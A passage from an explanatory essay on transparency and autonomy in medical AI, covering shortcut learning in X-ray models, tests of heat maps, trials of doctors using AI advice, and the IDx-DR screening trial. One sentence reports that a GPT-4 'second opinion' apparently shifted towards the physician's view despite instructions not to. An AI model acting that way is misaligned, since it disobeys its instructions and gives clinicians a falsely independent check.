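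The graphs also suggested that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the risk of death, which the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that the cause is again earlier and more aggressive care. The readable additive model was nearly as accurate as the neural networks. It beat logistic regression by 0.014 on this dataset, while the neural networks had beaten it by about 0.02.

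External validation would probably have missed the asthma fault. If doctors at a second hospital also sent asthma patients to intensive care, few of those patients would have died, and the model's predictions would have looked correct. Shadow deployment would also have missed it, because doctors would still have decided whom to admit. A trial in which the model's predictions determined who was admitted could have exposed the fault, but only after patients who were sent home had died.

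Reading the model has limits too. The asthma term stood out because it contradicted what doctors know, and a false pattern that sounded plausible might have gone unnoticed. The records also don't show how high the corrected term should be, because they contain few people with asthma who went without intensive treatment. An additive model also becomes hard to review as it grows. The pneumonia model had 56 terms, but a second model, for predicting which patients would soon return to hospital, had more than 4,000, and Caruana and colleagues showed only the six most important terms for each of three patients.

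### Letters and arrows on COVID-19 X-rays

Asthma does matter to a pneumonia patient, but the models had its effect backwards. A *shortcut*, by contrast, is a cue that predicts the answer in the training data but has no medical bearing on it. During the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams reported networks that could detect the disease on chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks in the same way to find out what they relied on. The study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021.

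The usual training data made a shortcut very likely. The X-rays without COVID-19, 112,120 of them, came from a single American hospital. The 408 X-rays with COVID-19 came from figures in scientific papers and from websites. A network could therefore get nearly every answer right by telling the two collections apart. For comparison, the team assembled a second dataset, in which both kinds of X-ray came from one region of Spain. They tested each network on new X-rays from its own dataset and then on the other dataset. DeGrave and colleagues report these areas under the ROC curve:

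| Training data | New X-rays from the same dataset | X-rays from the other dataset |
|---|---:|---:|
| American hospital and online images | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| One Spanish region | 0.995 | 0.70 |

A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, so the networks lost roughly half of their advantage over chance when tested on outside data. The Spanish data did not help, although the team had expected it to. Simpler networks showed the same drop.

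The team then used saliency maps to look for the cause. Some maps marked the lungs, but many marked the letters that label the left or right side of the body, arrows drawn on the image, or the image's corners. To check whether the letters mattered, the researchers swapped them between an X-ray with COVID-19 and one without. On the X-ray without COVID-19, this change raised the network's estimate of the chance of disease from about one in a million to about one in two. Swapping random patches of the same size had a much smaller effect.

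External validation revealed a problem, the saliency maps suggested what it was, and the swap confirmed it. The swap is the strongest evidence of the three about the letters, and it doesn't require understanding the network's weights. But someone had to think of trying it, and the maps helped with that.

External validation alone would have missed any shortcut that worked in both datasets. DeGrave and colleagues found that the patient's position in the image was one such shortcut. The patient's sex could be another, since networks can recognise it on X-rays from new hospitals. If more men than women had COVID-19 in both datasets, a network could use sex to improve its score in both. Even the 0.76 may therefore overstate how well the network detected disease. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that explainable AI should be a prerequisite for using such models in clinics. But saliency maps might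 miss some of these shortcuts too. If a network inferred sex from the shape of the chest, its map would centre on the chest and look reasonable.

Better data might prevent more of these faults than either method would catch. In *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays*, Janizek told Physics World that changing the network's design had little effect, while collecting better data had a large one. He and DeGrave recommend that every hospital in a study supply X-rays both with and without the disease. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* supports this advice. It describes networks built to search datasets for particular shortcuts. Tests with these networks showed that image sharpness and contrast revealed the diagnosis in COVIDx, an early public collection compiled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals.

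### Shortcuts in newer models

Medical image models have grown much larger since 2020, and many now start from a *foundation model*, a general network that developers train on a very large dataset and then adapt to particular tasks. Such models can still rely on the wrong cues. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) describes a test of 20 foundation models for pathology, the study of tissue under the microscope, on images from 34 medical centres. In several of the models, the internal representation of an image depended more on which centre it came from than on the type of tissue. According to the survey, a model may carry this information without using it. But when the researchers deliberately correlated centre with diagnosis in the training data, models with easier access to such technical cues made more errors.

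Chest drains are a particularly worrying shortcut. Doctors insert these tubes to treat a collapsed lung, so an X-ray that shows one usually comes from a patient they have already diagnosed. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier network whose area under the ROC curve for collapsed lung was 0.940 on X-rays with drains and 0.770 on those without. The overall figure would not have shown this gap. The lower figure is the relevant one for autonomous diagnosis, because people relying on it would normally have no drain.

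Like the asthma rule, this shortcut comes from treatment. External validation would probably miss it, because hospitals everywhere treat collapsed lungs with drains. Researchers could find it without explaining the network, by testing it separately on X-rays with and without drains. But someone first had to suspect that the network relied on drains, then label thousands of images by whether they showed one.

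Pedersen and colleagues looked for the same fault in MedCLIP, a newer model trained on both X-rays and medical text. It scored 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without, a much smaller gap. When they attached small classifiers to successive stages of the network, they saw patterns in the later stages consistent with a drain shortcut. The evidence is only suggestive, partly because the data were poor. Software had produced the drain labels for patients without a collapsed lung, and it had missed a drain in three of the five images the team inspected. Another dataset included an X-ray of a skull labelled with lung diseases.

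Researchers know much less about where a shortcut sits inside a network. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) aims to find the components of a chest X-ray model that respond to marks on the image. According to the paper, no earlier work is known to have done this for a medical model of that type. If the approach works, developers might be able to disable a shortcut directly, much as an expert can delete the asthma term. For now, heat maps remain the usual explanation for medical images.

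### How software draws a heat map

Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, is one of the most common methods. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, applied it to a standard image network as follows:

1. The network turns an X-ray of 320 by 320 points into 1,024 small grids, each of 10 by 10 cells. Each grid records how strongly one learned pattern appears in each part of the image.
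2. For each grid, the software calculates how much the score for a given disease would change if the values in the grid rose slightly. This becomes the grid's weight.
3. The software multiplies every grid by its weight and adds the grids together, cell by cell.
4. It sets negative totals to zero, which leaves only the evidence in favour of the disease.
5. It stretches the result over the X-ray and colours the areas with high values.

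Suppose a network had only two grids of four cells each. The first has a 4 in the top left cell, zeros elsewhere and a weight of 2. The second has a 3 in the bottom right cell, zeros elsewhere and a weight of −1. Multiplying each grid by its weight and adding the results gives 8 in the top left and −3 in the bottom right. The software sets the −3 to zero, so only the top left quarter of the X-ray lights up. The viewer can't see that the bottom right quarter counted against the disease.

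Each cell in a 10 by 10 grid covers a tenth of the X-ray's width, which is too coarse to outline a small tumour. In this type of network, the cell totals from step 3 also add up to the disease score, apart from fixed constants. Chapagai and colleagues point out that the map therefore rearranges the evidence behind the score and is not an independent check on it.

### Tests of heat maps

A heat map could be useful because it marks the disease or because it shows what the model relied on. The maps that highlighted letters on the COVID-19 X-rays were informative because they showed that the model relied on something other than the disease.

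Heat maps are worse than radiologists at marking disease. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) compared seven heat-map methods with radiologists on ten kinds of finding. One measure was the hit rate, the share of cases in which the map's brightest point fell inside the area that other radiologists had outlined. Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven, but its hit rate was on average 29 per cent below the radiologists', and 66 per cent below for lung lesions. Chapagai and colleagues later measured hit rates of 0.575 for a standard image network and 0.381 for a vision transformer, a newer design, against 0.888 for radiologists. The results can be worse on three-dimensional scans. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist found that 37 of 150 Grad-CAM maps marked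 the right slice of the scan and none marked the core of the lesion.

When a map has a low hit rate, it is difficult to know whether the map misrepresents the model or correctly shows that the model relied on the wrong part of the image, as Saporta and colleagues acknowledge. A better way to test whether maps track the model is to replace its trained weights with random ones. This erases what the model learned about disease, so a map that hardly changes cannot have been showing what the model had learned. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) included this in a set of tests, and all eight methods it examined failed at least one. Both of Chapagai and colleagues' networks passed the random-weights test with Grad-CAM, which shows that the maps depend on the training, though not that they represent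 it accurately.

In *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues altered the X-rays. For one commercial prototype, the alterations cut the area under the ROC curve by 8.6 per cent while the heat maps stayed the same. A doctor could not have told from the maps that the model had become less accurate.

For autonomous diagnosis, the most useful property would be a warning that a particular result is wrong. Software could then hand that case to a clinician. Chapagai and colleagues tested for this on more than 300,000 decisions per network, using X-rays from the hospital that supplied the training data, from Stanford Hospital and from two hospitals in Hanoi. They measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest:

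concentration = share of the heat inside the chest area / share of the image that the chest area covers

If the chest area fills 60 per cent of an image and contains 93 per cent of the heat, the concentration is 93 divided by 60, or 1.55. The standard network's typical value was between 1.55 and 1.67, whether its positive results were right or wrong. A false positive usually comes from something in the chest that looks like disease, so its map looks reasonable too.

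The network's confidence, meaning how far its score was above the cut-off, was a better guide to its errors than how concentrated its maps were. In Hanoi, 57 per cent of the findings it flagged were wrong. Among the half with the highest confidence, 42 per cent were wrong, compared with 50 per cent among the half with the most concentrated maps. Adding the maps to a confidence-based warning system never improved it by a useful amount. In Hanoi, it made the system worse for the standard network, because concentrated maps were associated with fewer errors there but slightly more at the training hospital.

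The study is good evidence against treating a sensible-looking map as reassurance about one patient. An important limitation is that it tested only one way of summarising a map. It also doesn't show that maps are useless for finding shortcuts across a whole dataset, which is how DeGrave and colleagues used them.

It also illustrates a fault that heat maps are not designed to show. At Stanford, the network still ranked patients reasonably well for fluid in the lungs, with an area under the curve above 0.82. But the cut-off chosen on the training hospital's data was far too high for the new X-rays, so sensitivity fell from 42 per cent to under 1 per cent. Developers can find this fault immediately through external validation and fix it by choosing a new cut-off using local patients' data.

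### Interpretable models or explanations after the fact

Rudin's case for interpretable models is strongest for problems like the pneumonia one, where the inputs are named facts. The additive model was nearly as accurate as the neural networks, and anyone who knew medicine could see its faults. X-rays are harder, because a term for the brightness of one point means nothing to a doctor. *MedicalPatchNet* (2025) presents a chest X-ray model designed to be interpretable, which analyses an image patch by patch. But when the developers tried two other interpretable designs on the same task of recognising 14 labels, one stayed close to chance and the other gave meaningful predictions for only a few labels. So it would be premature to assume that an interpretable model can always replace an opaque one.

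Other critics object to post hoc explanations without sharing all of Rudin's hopes for interpretable models. Hatherley and colleagues summarise several of their arguments. Babic and colleagues call such explanations "fool's gold" because they rationalise the output in a way that makes users feel they understand it. The "false hope" article, by Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, raises a similar worry. Experiments support these worries. Adebayo and colleagues found that some methods produce reassuring explanations even for untrained models. They later found that explanations may fail to reveal a false cue that nobody already suspects. If that is right, the letters on the COVID-19 X-rays were a fairly easy case, since researchers already knew from a pneumonia model that text on X-rays could mislead a network.

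Hatherley and colleagues accept that post hoc explanations may not reliably detect false cues, but argue that critics expect too much of them. They point out that scientists learn from simplified models that are literally false, and cite an experiment in which radiologists identified lung lesions more accurately with heat maps than with the AI's output alone. They think explanations should come with information about how developers built and tested the system, and reject the idea that any single technique will solve the black box problem.

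Sonna and Grastien (2026) try to avoid the approximation in *Bridging AI and Clinical Reasoning* by using *abductive explanations*. An abductive explanation is a smallest set of facts about a patient that guarantees the model's output, whatever the other facts are. Suppose a model rates a pneumonia patient as low risk, and the explanation is "under 50, has asthma". Then the model will rate every patient under 50 with asthma as low risk, and neither fact alone would guarantee that rating. A doctor would see the problem at once. This partly answers Rudin's argument that a separate explanation must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation can leave out most of the model and still be true. But Sonna and Grastien define the method for lists of yes-or-no facts, and a guarantee about thousands of points in an X-ray would probably mean little to a doctor.

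The critics seem right that a heat map shouldn't reassure anyone about an individual diagnosis. Explanations still seem useful, as Hatherley and colleagues argue. Developers can use them to look for shortcuts before release, as long as they confirm what they find with experiments like the letter swap.

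## Experiments on whether doctors catch AI errors

The argument for waiting depends on doctors catching some of an opaque system's errors when they review each case. Researchers have tested this by giving doctors bad AI advice. Many doctors followed it, and in one large experiment explanations did little to stop them. Doctors have also rejected a lot of good advice, so some writers argue that patients would be better off with the AI alone.

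### Biased advice about respiratory failure

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who care for hospital patients in 13 American states. Each clinician read short case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, which included their symptoms, physical examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray. The clinicians then judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

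According to The Hospitalist, the first two of the nine vignettes came without AI, to establish how accurate the clinicians were on their own. The next six came with an AI model's predictions, and the last with advice from a hypothetical colleague. The model was reasonably accurate in three of the six AI vignettes, and the researchers had deliberately biased it in the other three. Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of a model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or older.

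The researchers randomly chose 226 of the clinicians to see a heat map with each prediction, while the other 231 saw the prediction alone. For the biased models, the maps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, which is common in old age. Without AI predictions, the clinicians were right 73.0 per cent of the time. The table shows the change from this figure in percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets.

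| | Prediction alone | Prediction with heat map |
|---|---:|---:|
| Accurate model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The biased model reduced accuracy to about 62 per cent, and the heat maps raised it to only about 64 per cent. That improvement could easily be due to chance, since its confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points. Even an improvement of 7.2 points would not have restored accuracy to its original level.

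The reason, according to Sarah Jabbour, is that clinicians have to understand both the AI's explanation and what it implies about the model. A doctor who sees a bright patch over the bones would have to work out that the model was responding to the patient's age, which is hard to do while diagnosing the patient.

Suppose a hospital's model is accurate for most patients but biased for one group. By these figures, clinicians using it without heat maps would gain 2.9 points of accuracy on most patients and lose 11.3 on the biased group, so their average accuracy would fall if that group made up more than roughly a fifth of patients. In a real hospital, the loss might be smaller because doctors who doubt a prediction can re-examine the patient, or larger because busy doctors have less time to doubt it.

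### Wrong advice in other settings

Other experiments have found the same automation bias. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews one by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent. The researchers had invented the suggestions and made far more of them wrong than a real product would, so the size of the effect in practice is unknown.

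An AI system can also mislead people by failing to flag a disease. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, ten British breast-screening readers looked at cancers that the AI had failed to mark. Their median sensitivity on these cases was 71 per cent without the AI and 39 per cent with it. The study was small, but this kind of error is worrying because the patient goes home believing she is healthy.

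Doctors might follow bad advice regardless of its source. When researchers gave physicians wrong advice, telling some that it came from an AI and others that it came from a human expert, both groups' accuracy fell by about the same amount.

Training doesn't reliably prevent doctors from being misled by AI errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They worked through six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the six vignettes. These doctors scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 per cent for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. Their first-choice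 diagnosis was right 76.1 per cent of the time, compared with 90.5 per cent for the others. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that about 70 per cent of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. Since every doctor had taken the course, the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

Doctors sometimes agree with a wrong AI for reasons other than automation bias. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro had 13 Spanish family doctors hold 260 voice consultations with simulated patients. In some of these, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses. When its main suggestion was wrong, doctors made the same mistake in 55.8 per cent of cases if they could see the suggestion and 38.8 per cent if they couldn't, a difference that was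 not statistically significant. Some patients mislead both doctors and AI, and in those cases a doctor's review offers little protection, however independent the doctor is.

### Good advice that doctors reject

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo et al., 2024) reports an experiment from late 2023 in which 50 American physicians had an hour to work through up to six difficult cases based on real patients. All could use their normal resources, such as medical reference sites, and half could also use GPT-4. Graders scored the answers without knowing which group they came from. They awarded points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps.

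Physicians' median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, an estimated difference of 2 points (confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent, an estimated 16 points above the physicians who had only their normal resources.

This was a secondary finding, and GPT-4 answered only six cases, three times each. The confidence interval for its advantage runs from 2 to 30 points. The researchers had carefully refined the model's prompt, while the physicians had no training in writing prompts. Clinicians had also already examined the patients, chosen the relevant facts and summarised them. Goh and colleagues warn against using the result to justify running language models without a doctor's oversight. The result does suggest that giving doctors a capable model isn't enough to make them as good as the model.

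Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, tested 97 participants, most of them kidney specialists, on complex kidney cases. An answer counted as correct if the right diagnosis was among the participant's top three. Participants were correct in 37.2 per cent of cases without AI and in 57.5 per cent with suggestions from GPT-5. GPT-5 alone was correct in 77.1 per cent, which suggests that participants did not use some of its correct suggestions.

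Participants in the AI group answered each case before seeing GPT-5's suggestion and could then revise their answer. On 178 occasions, they were wrong at first and GPT-5 was right. They corrected 85 of these answers and kept a wrong answer in the other 93. Only one of the 69 answers that were right at first became wrong after a wrong suggestion. However, the 69 seem to include cases in which GPT-5 was also right, so this figure probably understates how easily bad advice could mislead participants.

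AI advice doesn't always help doctors read images better either. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises a keynote in which Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School described a randomised study of 227 radiologists. The AI was better than 78 per cent of them at ranking chest X-rays by the likelihood of disease, but seeing its output did not improve their average accuracy. Rajpurkar blames *automation neglect*, which means giving the AI's output less weight than it deserves.

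So doctors can trust AI too much or too little. They need to tell good advice from bad, and a system that doesn't show its reasoning gives them little information for doing that.

### Ways of making the pair work better

Several recent trials are more favourable to doctors who work with AI. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) used the same cases and scoring method as Goh and colleagues, but they designed how doctors and AI worked together. In one version, 43 doctors first wrote their own assessments. A customised GPT-4 then gave its assessment and summarised where it agreed and disagreed with the doctor's, and the doctors could revise their answers. In the other, 27 doctors consulted the AI from the start.

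Physicians scored 75 per cent with normal resources, 82 per cent when the AI gave a second opinion and 85 per cent when the AI gave its opinion first. The AI alone scored 87 or 90 per cent (the paper gives both figures), which was not significantly higher than the scores of physicians working with it. The comparison used only 30 AI answers, so it could have missed a real difference. The researchers also saw signs that the AI adjusted its "independent" opinion towards the physician's, despite instructions not to, which would make it less useful as a second opinion.

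*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a larger gain in Pakistan. Among 58 doctors trained to use AI, those with a language model scored 71.4 per cent and those without one scored 42.6 per cent. The model alone still scored 11.5 points more than the doctors who used it. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 American physicians answered questions about managing patients' care, which often have no single right answer. Those with GPT-4 again scored higher.

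Explanations in words may be more useful than heat maps. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 patients from a scan and a short description. Some worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's answer as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, as a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each, or as a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 points over no AI and by 7.2 points over the diagnosis with little or no explanation. The ranked list gave no significant improvement.

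Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explanations help physicians find and correct errors, but some of their own results are evidence against this. When GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis about 30 per cent of the time, whether they saw step-by-step reasoning or hardly any explanation. When they saw the ranked list, they did so 80 per cent of the time. The step-by-step format may have helped mainly by making radiologists more likely to accept correct diagnoses. GPT-4 was also right more often in that format, in 80 per cent of cases instead of 75.

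A simple warning might help doctors reject bad advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1, whose recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of six cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light for each recommendation, coloured according to the average rating from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. The traffic light indicated when to be suspicious without explaining how ChatGPT had reached its answer, so the result is evidence that doctors can get some of the hoped-for benefit of explanations without them.

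The best evidence for doctors working with AI comes from real patients. In a Swedish trial called MASAI, which Sánchez reviews, almost 106,000 women had their mammograms read either by radiologists with AI support or by two radiologists, the standard method. AI support increased the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44 per cent. The number of cancers that appeared between screening rounds, a way to check for missed ones, was no higher. In a colonoscopy trial with 685 patients, AI increased the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent.

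Sánchez suggests that these tasks suit a doctor working with an AI because the doctor can quickly check a spot the AI has marked. Checking a language model's diagnosis takes about as much thought as reaching one independently. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it fits the results fairly well. If it is right, doctors' review is weakest for the open-ended diagnoses where people most want it.

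### Whether AI alone will be better than both

In August 2026, the medical journal *JAMA* published an opinion piece, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, by Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla. They answer that it probably will, for five cognitive tasks:

- getting relevant information from patients
- listing the possible diagnoses
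- choosing diagnostic tests
- prescribing treatment in line with guidelines
- managing chronic diseases

They say generative AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at all five, and they expect it to be ready to work alone in some, and maybe many, areas of care by 2030.

Emanuel is a bioethicist and a former White House health adviser. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) notes that Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health and that Vinod Khosla has investments in Curai, OpenAI and other AI ventures. Both Khoslas could profit if medicine adopted autonomous AI, which doesn't make them wrong but is a good reason to check their evidence carefully.

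Some of the evidence compares AI with doctors working alone. In one study, OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60 per cent of 377 complex cases, while 20 physicians did so in 15.9 per cent of a subset of 302. In another, a Microsoft system solved about four times as many difficult cases as physicians did, but the physicians had no access to colleagues, textbooks or the internet. A randomised trial with real patients may be more persuasive. In the trial, people with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care.

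Emanuel and colleagues claim that a doctor's supervision will make AI's results worse. They rely on a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. It found that combining humans with AI improved results when humans were better than AI, but led to worse results than AI alone when AI was better. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies also found that doctors with AI did not outperform medical AI alone.

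A little algebra shows when this happens. Let *a* be the share of cases the AI gets right, *s* the share of its right answers that the doctor spoils, and *f* the share of its wrong answers that the doctor fixes. Then

accuracy of the pair = a(1 − s) + (1 − a)f

and the pair beats the AI alone only if

(1 − a)f > as

Suppose the doctor changes 5 per cent of the AI's right answers to wrong ones. If the AI is right 80 per cent of the time, the doctor has to fix more than 20 per cent of its errors to improve overall accuracy. If it is right 95 per cent of the time, the doctor has to fix more than 95 per cent of them. As AI improves, doctors can only help if they overrule it less often or become very good at spotting its mistakes.

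A doctor who adds more errors than they catch can still reduce harm if the errors they catch are more serious. Suppose that, in 1,000 cases, a doctor changes ten of the AI's correct answers to minor errors, each doing 1 unit of harm, and catches two serious errors that would have done 9 units each. Together, the doctor and AI make eight more errors than the AI alone but do 8 fewer units of harm. The experiments on doctors working with AI mostly counted correct answers, so they can't rule out that doctors reduce harm in this way.

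The main medical associations disagree with Emanuel and colleagues. The American Medical Association prefers the term "augmented intelligence", to emphasise that AI should assist doctors. The American College of Physicians says that AI "should not replace physician decision-making". In his book *A Giant Leap*, the physician Robert Wachter predicts that doctors aided by AI will provide the best care, and that care from AI alone will be medicine's "economy class".

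In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, responds that he doubts anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency room, and that he doesn't think performing a diagnostic test amounts to practising medicine. This is a fair point about the rest of doctors' work, but it doesn't refute the narrower claim about the five tasks. The associations also have an interest in the outcome, because they represent the people whose work is at stake.

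The claim that AI alone gives the best care is still a forecast, because none of the trials described here followed patients to compare doctors alone, AI alone and the two together. Emanuel and colleagues acknowledge that most of the evidence comes from simulations rather than ordinary care, and that a few recent studies found doctors to be as good as AI or better. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a review of 4,609 clinical studies of language models, in which the models outperformed humans in only a third of direct comparisons. They did so less often when the tasks were more realistic and the humans more experienced. However, most of the published studies tested models that are now out of date.

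### Loss of skill

The opinion piece also predicts that doctors will get worse as they rely on AI. The main evidence for this *deskilling* comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues studied colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced it. The share of patients in whom the doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4 per cent in the three months before to 22.4 per cent in the three months after.

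As Sánchez points out, this was not a randomised trial, and the season or the mix of patients might explain the drop. It also can't show whether the loss lasts. If the effect is real, it weakens the argument for waiting, because the doctors meant to catch the AI's errors would gradually get worse at it during the wait. It would also be a problem for autonomous diagnosis, since somebody has to take over the cases that the AI can't handle.

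### What doctors could learn from a transparent system

Most arguments for transparency concern what doctors owe to patients. Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025) argue in *Critical Engagement* that transparency could also make doctors better at their work. They use "critical engagement" to mean that a doctor treats the AI somewhat like a colleague, looking at its reasons and deciding whether they should change the doctor's own view.

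In one example, a doctor favours one treatment and the AI recommends another. The doctor finds that the patient's ethnicity contributed to the recommendation, looks into it, learns of an associated genetic risk she had overlooked, and changes her mind. If the AI had been opaque, she could have reached the same decision by deferring to it, but she would have learned nothing that could help her next patient. In a different case, finding that ethnicity contributed to the recommendation might show her that the AI had made a mistake.

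Lim and colleagues cite some evidence that this can happen in research. In a study of cardiac arrest patients, a model's predictions drew attention to creatinine, a substance doctors measure in blood, and researchers went on to develop a new score that included it.

The experiment on respiratory failure suggests that critical engagement may be hard in practice. The heat maps showed clinicians that the biased model was relying on the wrong things, but the clinicians mostly failed to use this information. Lim and colleagues could reply that their argument concerns explanations that match the model closely and are easy for doctors to understand, and that heat maps often fall short of both. They think transparency is one reason to prefer a model, which a hospital should weigh against any loss of accuracy, and they don't claim that it is necessary or always outweighs its drawbacks.

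Their argument supports giving doctors transparent AI more than it supports delaying autonomous diagnosis. It does suggest that removing doctors has a drawback that accuracy figures would not measure, because a patient who uses an AI once has little opportunity to get better at judging it.

### If doctors' review works poorly

These experiments weaken the assumption that doctors protect patients from opaque errors, but the implications depend on how good the tool is. Hospitals shouldn't use a tool even as an adviser if it does more harm than doctors working alone and doctors fail to correct most of its errors, as happened with the biased models in the respiratory failure experiment. If a tool does less harm than doctors and their review adds nothing, requiring that review is a poor reason to delay autonomous diagnosis. Someone has to test the tool on patients like the hospital's own to find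 out which situation applies, because evidence that review works poorly is consistent with both.

Doctors' experience with a tool is not a substitute for such a test. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns doctors of possible sepsis, before anyone independently evaluated it. An external validation on 38,455 hospital stays, which Sánchez describes, found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88 per cent of its alerts were false. Doctors see alerts one patient at a time, so they had little chance of noticing the pattern. A long period of use by doctors might therefore reveal much less about a tool's safety than people who argue for waiting hope, unless researchers also measure what happens to patients.

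Poor review is also unfair to doctors. Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026) relays a question from the legal scholar Michelle Mello about an AI that has been right the last 20 times and then makes a mistake. The patient will sue the doctor, who has learned to trust the AI. Having a doctor review the AI's work gives the patient someone to hold responsible, even though that doctor may not have been able to prevent the error.

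Rajpurkar proposes dividing the work between AI and doctors instead of having doctors review everything. The AI would read the cases it is confident about, and doctors would read the rest and see its output only when they were unsure. This would already be autonomous diagnosis for the confident cases, so it would be safe only if the AI were reliably right when confident. But the chest X-ray network that researchers tested in Hanoi was often wrong even in its more confident findings.

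## Diabetic eye screening without a doctor's reading

In April 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a program that screens people with diabetes for eye disease. It analyses photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and decides whether the person should see an eye specialist, without a doctor reading the photographs first. It was the first autonomous diagnostic AI the FDA authorised, so it is the earliest evidence of what the agency will accept in place of a doctor. The program is now called LumineticsCore, and its maker, formerly IDx, is now Digital Diagnostics.

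Diabetic retinopathy damages the small blood vessels of the retina, often without early symptoms, and treatment works best when it starts early. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) write in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* that the disease causes more than 24,000 Americans a year to lose vision, and that fewer than half of people with diabetes keep to the recommended schedule of eye examinations. Without the software, many patients would have had no examination.

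### From the camera to the result

In the trial that led to authorisation, the process had four steps:

1. A member of the clinic's staff took two photographs of each eye, one centred on the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and one on the fovea, the point of sharpest vision.
2. The software checked the focus, colour and exposure, and whether the right part of the retina was in view. If the quality was too low, the operator had up to three attempts, then widened the patient's pupils with eye drops and had three more.
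3. Separate detectors searched for the lesions that doctors associate with the disease, including microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the blood vessels), bleeding and fatty deposits called exudates. Most of the detectors were neural networks, which the developers had trained on more than a million small patches of retinal images.
4. Another algorithm, trained separately, combined the detectors' outputs into one result for the patient.

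The software gives the clinic one of two results, with no reason for either. According to Retinal Physician's *FDA approves first AI device to detect diabetic retinopathy*, either it has detected more than mild retinopathy and the patient should see an eye specialist, or it has not and the patient should be screened again in 12 months.

### The pivotal trial

Between January and July 2017, ten primary care practices across the United States enrolled 900 adults who had diabetes but had not been diagnosed with retinopathy. IDx paid for the trial, and the FDA advised on its design. An outside firm locked the software before the first patient enrolled and kept the images and results from IDx until the trial ended. The camera operators had never photographed an eye and received four hours of training.

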